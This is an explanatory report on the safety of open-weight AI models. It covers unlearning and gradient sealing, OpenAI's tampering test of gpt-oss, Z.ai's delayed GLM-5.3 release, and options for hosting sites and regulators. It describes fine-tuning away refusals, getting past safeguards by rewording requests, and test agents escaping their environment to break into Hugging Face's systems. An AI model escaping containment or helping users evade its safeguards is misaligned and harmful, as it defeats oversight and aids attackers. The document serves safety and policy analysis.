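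Proud and Fram wanted a method that a developer could apply after tests revealed a dangerous ability. It had to withstand tampering and leave related skills intact. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge (geography, film directors and the programming language Perl) in models with 67 million to 8 billion weights. None of the methods they tried met all their requirements.

Facts that seemed to have been removed were often still in the model. After the deepest RMU edits, the models picked the right ending for a statement about geography only 47% to 60% of the time. When Proud and Fram instead asked, yes or no, whether each possible answer was correct and ranked the answers by how strongly the model leaned towards yes, the true answer came first every time. All 24 versions of this edit also damaged the model's other abilities more than the researchers had allowed.

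The researchers tried to stop the model from writing working Perl programs while preserving its skill in two other languages, Python and Bash. Editing all 36 layers of the model at once made this hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved declined slowly, then fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps. The researchers tried to stop five further runs at the right moment, but three damaged the model's Bash skill before removing enough of its Perl skill. The researchers then added Bash to the examples of what the model should keep, but the same thing happened in all five new runs.

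Editing a single layer kept damage to the model's other skills within the limits, but these edits lost at least half their effect after eight examples. Broader edits usually exceeded the damage limits.

Saving a model may undo very small edits to its weights. Developers usually train a model with more decimal places than they keep in the released file, and rounding can return a slightly changed weight to its old value. In one comparison, the edit's effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than during training. A developer that tests the model only before saving it could therefore wrongly believe it had removed an ability that is still in the released file.

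Proud and Fram also tried to find the particular weights or internal features that hold a fact and edit only those. Four such methods gave no clear improvement over less targeted edits. They conclude, "Post-hoc unlearning cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today." A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Their experiments used small models and harmless subjects, so they can't rule out that some method would work on a larger model or a more self-contained body of knowledge. But a developer that wants to rely on unlearning has to show that it works, and so far there is little evidence that it does.

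### Making a subject hard to learn

Even a model that knows nothing about a subject may learn it quickly. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this learning before the weights are released. They tested existing methods with facts about authors that the model had never seen. The methods lowered the model's initial scores, but training on further facts about the same authors raised them again. With RMU, one of these methods, the model's score for reproducing the text rose from 0.03 to 0.26.

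Their own method uses the many units inside a language model that work like gates. When the input to a gate is far enough below zero, almost nothing gets through, and small changes to the weights that feed it have almost no effect on the model's output. Training depends on such small effects, so it can hardly change those weights. The developer first trains a throwaway copy on the forbidden subject to see which gates open wider. They then train the original model to keep those gates closed for that subject while preserving its other abilities.

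A preliminary experiment suggests that the approach can find relevant gates but misses some of the routes by which a model learns. When Li and colleagues completely blocked training through the 10% of units that seemed most important in each layer, the model learned 24% less about the authors described in the training data. They report that the full method resisted retraining better than ordinary unlearning in several model families.

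These are the developers' own results, and Proud and Fram did not test the method. TAR and RepNoise also looked strong until other researchers attacked them. Gradient sealing works by slowing harmful training, so it may also be vulnerable to the attack Rosati and colleagues described, in which a knowledgeable attacker makes the model larger to restore fast learning.

### Web search and larger models

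An attacker doesn't have to teach a filtered model dangerous knowledge if the model can look it up. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models made good use of the abstracts that stood in for search results. When OpenAI tampered with gpt-oss to see how dangerous it could become, the company trained the model to browse the web because earlier work had shown that this substantially improved results on biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that the model still fell short of the company's "High" risk level.

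O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, a person could search for it without the model. This is true of a single fact, but a model may still help someone who doesn't know what to search for or can't follow a technical paper. The researchers had also deliberately chosen questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract, so the test shows that a filtered model can find answers in a text it is given. Working out why an experiment failed takes knowledge that may not be in any one document, and a model that wasn't trained on the field could be much worse at it, even with a search engine.

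A larger model can also supply knowledge that the filtered one lacks. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that attackers can train an open-weight model on answers from a safeguarded hosted one, which suggests that attackers may not need to collect all their training text by hand. Like tamper-resistant refusals, filtering protects people very little if an attacker can download an equally capable model without that protection.

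## What can developers, hosting sites and governments do about weights that cannot be recalled?

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so its most important decisions come before release. It can test what malicious users could do with the model, delay publishing the weights, or not publish them at all. After release, hosting sites can make copies harder to find, and governments can regulate the companies and people within their jurisdiction.

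### Testing a model without its safeguards

If people are going to remove a model's refusals, its developer should test the model without them. Few developers have published such a test. Wallace and colleagues observe that reports on earlier open-weight releases measured how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a retrained copy. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing a version fine-tuned for harm before release.

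OpenAI published that test in August 2025. It assumed the attacker understood machine learning, could collect specialised data and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. This is the right assumption for estimating the worst case, because one well-funded group could share its modified copy with everyone else.

OpenAI first rewarded the model for going along with unsafe requests. The model soon refused almost nothing and still did well on a general science test. OpenAI then trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, the model practised searching the web and answering questions about laboratory work, including some that required finding mistakes another model had planted in written procedures. For hacking, it practised on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

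OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that it had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models that were already available: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

Tampering made a large difference in biology. On long written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found in its own tests that the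 altered model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web access.

Training for hacking barely helped. The original model had never refused a hacking test, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of a program for flaws, but probably not on a company's live network without being noticed.

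OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the tampered model did not reach the "High" level in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. These findings contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI was judging its own product, and the test had gaps. The company did not try further pre-training on the biology documents it had filtered out, and its training data for both fields was fairly small. It also did not tamper with the rival open-weight models, which might have scored higher if it had. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

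The comparison with o3 could understate the risk added by publishing gpt-oss. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what attackers might get by jailbreaking the hosted model or splitting up their requests. Nobody outside the company could download that version, but anyone with enough skill could make an equivalent from gpt-oss. A score close to o3's is therefore evidence that gpt-oss was below the "High" level, but not that publishing it added no risk.

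Even so, the test is a much better guide to the danger than a refusal rate would be. It was also the right test for other developers' models. A late-2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, covered eight leading developers. Seven had published the weights of at least one model, and the survey found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of the releases it listed.

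There is no standard for how hard a developer has to try to break its own model. Casper and colleagues warn that this could encourage developers to add superficial safeguards that pass whichever tests they run. Outside testers would have less reason to choose easy tests, but they often finish after the model has been released. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July. An assessment at that stage can still show defenders what to expect, but it can't affect the decision to release. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 took place before the planned release of its weights, so a bad result could still have affected that decision.

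### The moving baseline

OpenAI's second argument for release, that similar models were already available, gets weaker if every developer uses it. Suppose a developer may publish a model if the tampered version scores no more than 3 points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous knowledge. Suppose also that the best score today is 40 and experts consider 70 dangerous. Ten releases, each scoring 3 points above the last, would reach 70, and the rule would allow all of them. A fixed limit of 60 would block the seventh, which would score 61.

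Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds, because a series of releases could otherwise reach high or critical levels without a clear jump at any one release. They also expect even small open-weight models may eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level.

AISI found that open-weight models' lag behind hosted ones in hacking skills has shrunk to between four and seven months. If a hosted model is chosen as a safe upper limit in spring, an open-weight model may match it by autumn.

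A fixed limit achieves little unless most of the developers who could exceed it respect it. One developer protects hardly anyone by withholding its model if an equally capable one is already on thousands of computers.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can do so in stages. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai wrote in the model card that this ability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training.

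According to Axios, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also lists prices for subscribers and for customers of Z.ai's programming interface, so access was not limited to those partners. But everyone used a hosted model, which Z.ai could still monitor, change or withdraw.

According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so once the company published them on 28 August, anyone running the model on their own hardware could do so without the screening and monitoring.

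A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as its reason for delaying an open release. They saw this as a sign that risk management for open weights in China was becoming more sophisticated. Concordia has worked with Z.ai on a risk management framework, so it is not fully independent. The model card lists scores on more than a dozen tests of ability but no results from the safety evaluation, so outsiders can't tell what Z.ai found in those two weeks or what result would have made it withhold the weights.

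A delay can give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same model. Z.ai claimed it had used its GLM models to find more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects at their maintainers' request.

Two weeks is a short time for repairs, however. Suppose that a fix is ready on the first day and that half of the remaining vulnerable computers install it every 30 days. After 14 days, the share that has done so is

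1 − 0.5^(14/30) ≈ 28%.

After 150 days it is about 97%. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders for roughly that long when it reported that GLM-5.3 had similar skills. The real figures would be lower for both periods, because some computers never get updated and writing a fix also takes time.

A delay can also expose faults in the model while the developer can still correct them, but it does not make the refusals more durable. Fasano and colleagues tested the public release of GLM-5.3, after the extra safety work, and could still get past its safeguards with simple techniques. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

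The licence is a weak substitute for that control. According to ITHome's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026), it lets users run the model locally, fine-tune it and use it commercially, and requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual turnover that want to offer the model to others as a service. The requirement covers the largest cloud companies, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but not a small company that sells access to a modified copy. Criminals would ignore the licence.

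### Other stages between hosted and open

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give people more access than a chat page allows without releasing the model's weights. The simplest is to let outsiders fine-tune the hosted model for a time. A developer using this as a trial would not want to screen out harmful training examples, because the purpose is to see what people would do with the weights. It could then change its safeguards before release or reconsider releasing the weights.

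A developer can also split the model, so that part of it runs on the user's computer and the rest on a server. The two must then exchange data for every word the model writes, which slows the model down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the part on the server. They can easily do this for small missing portions of small models, but researchers don't yet know how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or of the missing part.

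Developers could also lock a model to particular secure hardware, but this requires specialised machines that many users don't have. Or they could publish the model in an encrypted form that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods for doing this can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. Casper and colleagues consider both options useful in niche cases at best.

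All these arrangements leave the developer with some control and take away some of what users want from open weights, such as privacy or freedom from a provider's decisions. They make more sense as a trial period before release than as a replacement for it.

### What hosting sites can do

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, and Hugging Face is the most important. It has a content policy and removed one model that its publisher had marketed for attacks, but similar models stayed online. Casper and colleagues note that such platforms can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules.

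One difficulty is deciding what a rule should prohibit. A ban on models that don't refuse harmful requests would cover nearly every model without post-training, including many that researchers and companies use as a starting point. A ban on models intended for crime is easier to defend, but a publisher can get around it by describing the same file as a research tool. Rules about purpose will therefore tend to catch publishers who openly advertise a criminal use, whatever their files can do.

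The developer who likened a model without refusals to "an answering machine" regards removing refusals as legitimate, and security researchers do have uses for such models. Alan Woodward objected to offering them to everybody without restriction. A site could address both concerns by letting people publish modified models but leaving them out of search results, or by asking users to identify themselves before downloading one.

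It could also require publishers of modified models to use verified accounts. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that apps on Google Play and six other Android app stores must come from verified accounts starting in September 2026. Such a rule for modified models would affect relatively few people, because a handful of accounts make most of the repackaged copies, but some honest publishers who prefer to stay anonymous would dislike it.

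Better detection would help with enforcement. Researchers have developed ways to tell from the weights alone which model a file descends from, and tests of whether two models were trained independently. A site could use these to recognise a model re-uploaded under a new name. Developers can also put an identifying mark in the weights, though it is hard to make one that survives modification without being noticeable. These methods don't show whether a copy is dangerous. The site would have to test each copy to find out, which is difficult because there are now millions of models.

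Removing a model from a hosting site can't eliminate it, because people can move to another site or share files privately. Removal can still make copies harder to find for the unskilled users who depend on them most. Uren makes a similar point about police operations against criminal networks, which he likens to mowing a lawn. Police disrupted the Bumblebee malware service in May 2024 and it was back by October, but criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding, and they trusted one another less. Sites would probably have to keep removing modified models in the same way for it to be of much use.

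Ownership may affect how a site uses its position. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI models run on, agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), writes that the site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and promises that it will remain open to models from every developer and will not require Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia benefits when more people run models, so it has a commercial reason to keep that promise and little reason to remove popular files. But as one of the world's most valuable companies, it also has more to lose from a scandal than Hugging Face does, and more money to spend on checking what the site hosts.

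### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts openly licensed models from some documentation duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer of a model that poses such risk, whether open or hosted, must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Protection against theft does little once anyone can download the model, but the other duties still make sense for open weights.

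The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its weights for any one token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A model of this design would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the limit, so a developer could train a very capable one and stay below it. The European Commission can designate a model on other grounds, which matters more as developers get better results from less computing.

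Under a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers should have safeguards that can withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how they release the model. No developer has shown how to do this for an open-weight model whose safety depends on refusals. The developer of such a model would have to rely instead on filtered training data, or on evidence that the model isn't dangerous without refusals.

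The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer could comply by deleting its official copy and asking hosting sites to delete theirs, but people who had already downloaded the file would still have it. Most people who modify models have few duties under these rules. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone as the provider of a new model only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

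The US accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't require a developer that hasn't signed it to keep weights private. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with hosted ones. The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June would be a poor precedent for such regulation, because it worked through one company's control of all access to the model, and nobody has that control over published weights.

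China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service there, so they fit a company that runs a chat service better than one that publishes model weights for people abroad to download.

### The case for restricting the most capable releases

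People who want restrictions base their argument on the fact that a developer can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to publish. Suppose waiting a month means losing benefits valued at C, but has a probability p of revealing a danger in time to prevent harm valued at H. Waiting is worthwhile when p × H > C, which can be true even for a small p if H is very large. The argument is weaker once somebody else publishes an equally capable model, because waiting then prevents much less harm.

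OpenAI's Greg Brockman warned on 17 August that open-weight models near the state of the art in hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Fasano and colleagues similarly argue that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Supporters of restrictions want registered access to be the norm for such models, at least until defenders have had time to prepare.

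Whatever these companies stand to gain from such a rule, the argument for it is strongest for abilities that could kill many people, where defenders can't just install a fix. It is weaker for hacking skills that several open-weight models already have.

### The case for leaving open weights free

Huang argues that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, and help spread leadership in AI across companies, institutions and communities. The article on GLM-5.3 also argues that competition between developers benefits every user. Casper and colleagues, who write mainly about the risks, agree that openness decentralises power and helps research. After DeepSeek released R1, for example, independent researchers could examine the internals of a nearly state-of-the-art model to study its safety.

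Defenders also have a practical reason to want these models. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated, safeguards stopped leading US models from helping, so it used GLM-5.2. A victim in the middle of a break-in may not have time to apply for special access.

Uren thinks attempts to keep dangerous models away from criminals are bound to fail. Uren's example is a hacker in Ethiopia who used two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker had little skill and usually claimed to have permission for the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each objection by rewording the request. Uren argues that such a person could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own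 computer, so governments should spend less effort on mandatory safeguards and export bans, and more on securing their own and companies' systems.

The case is good evidence that refusals don't stop ordinary hacking. It is weaker evidence against restricting open weights, because a provider that noticed the pattern could have closed the hacker's accounts, but nobody could have cut off access to a private copy. Uren's own defence of repeated police operations also suggests that a measure can be worth taking even if criminals eventually recover from it.

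Others doubt the danger is as great as the warnings suggest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites Kimi K3's weak results on ExploitBench in July, but GLM-5.3 has since done much better on the same test.

### How far one country's rules can reach

A country can forbid only its own developers to publish certain weights. Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are Chinese, so an American ban on publication would leave several of the most capable open-weight models available and mainly remove American alternatives. A ban on using foreign models would be easy to enforce against hospitals and software companies, but very hard against someone with a private copy.

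Governments have more influence over the businesses that people use to get and run large models. Hugging Face and the biggest American cloud companies have to obey US law, whoever developed the model. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which many of its users have to rent from a company that can ask who they are. Rules for these companies would not cover organised groups with their own machines or people who use foreign services. They would also matter less as models small enough to run on a laptop gain the same abilities.

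If the United States and China agreed on which abilities developers must test for with safeguards removed, the agreement would cover most of the leading open-weight developers. Each government would have to accept limits on companies it wants to see succeed, and would need a way to check that the other's developers tested honestly. Published weights make part of that checking easier because anyone can repeat the tests, but by then a model released after a dishonest test cannot be recalled.
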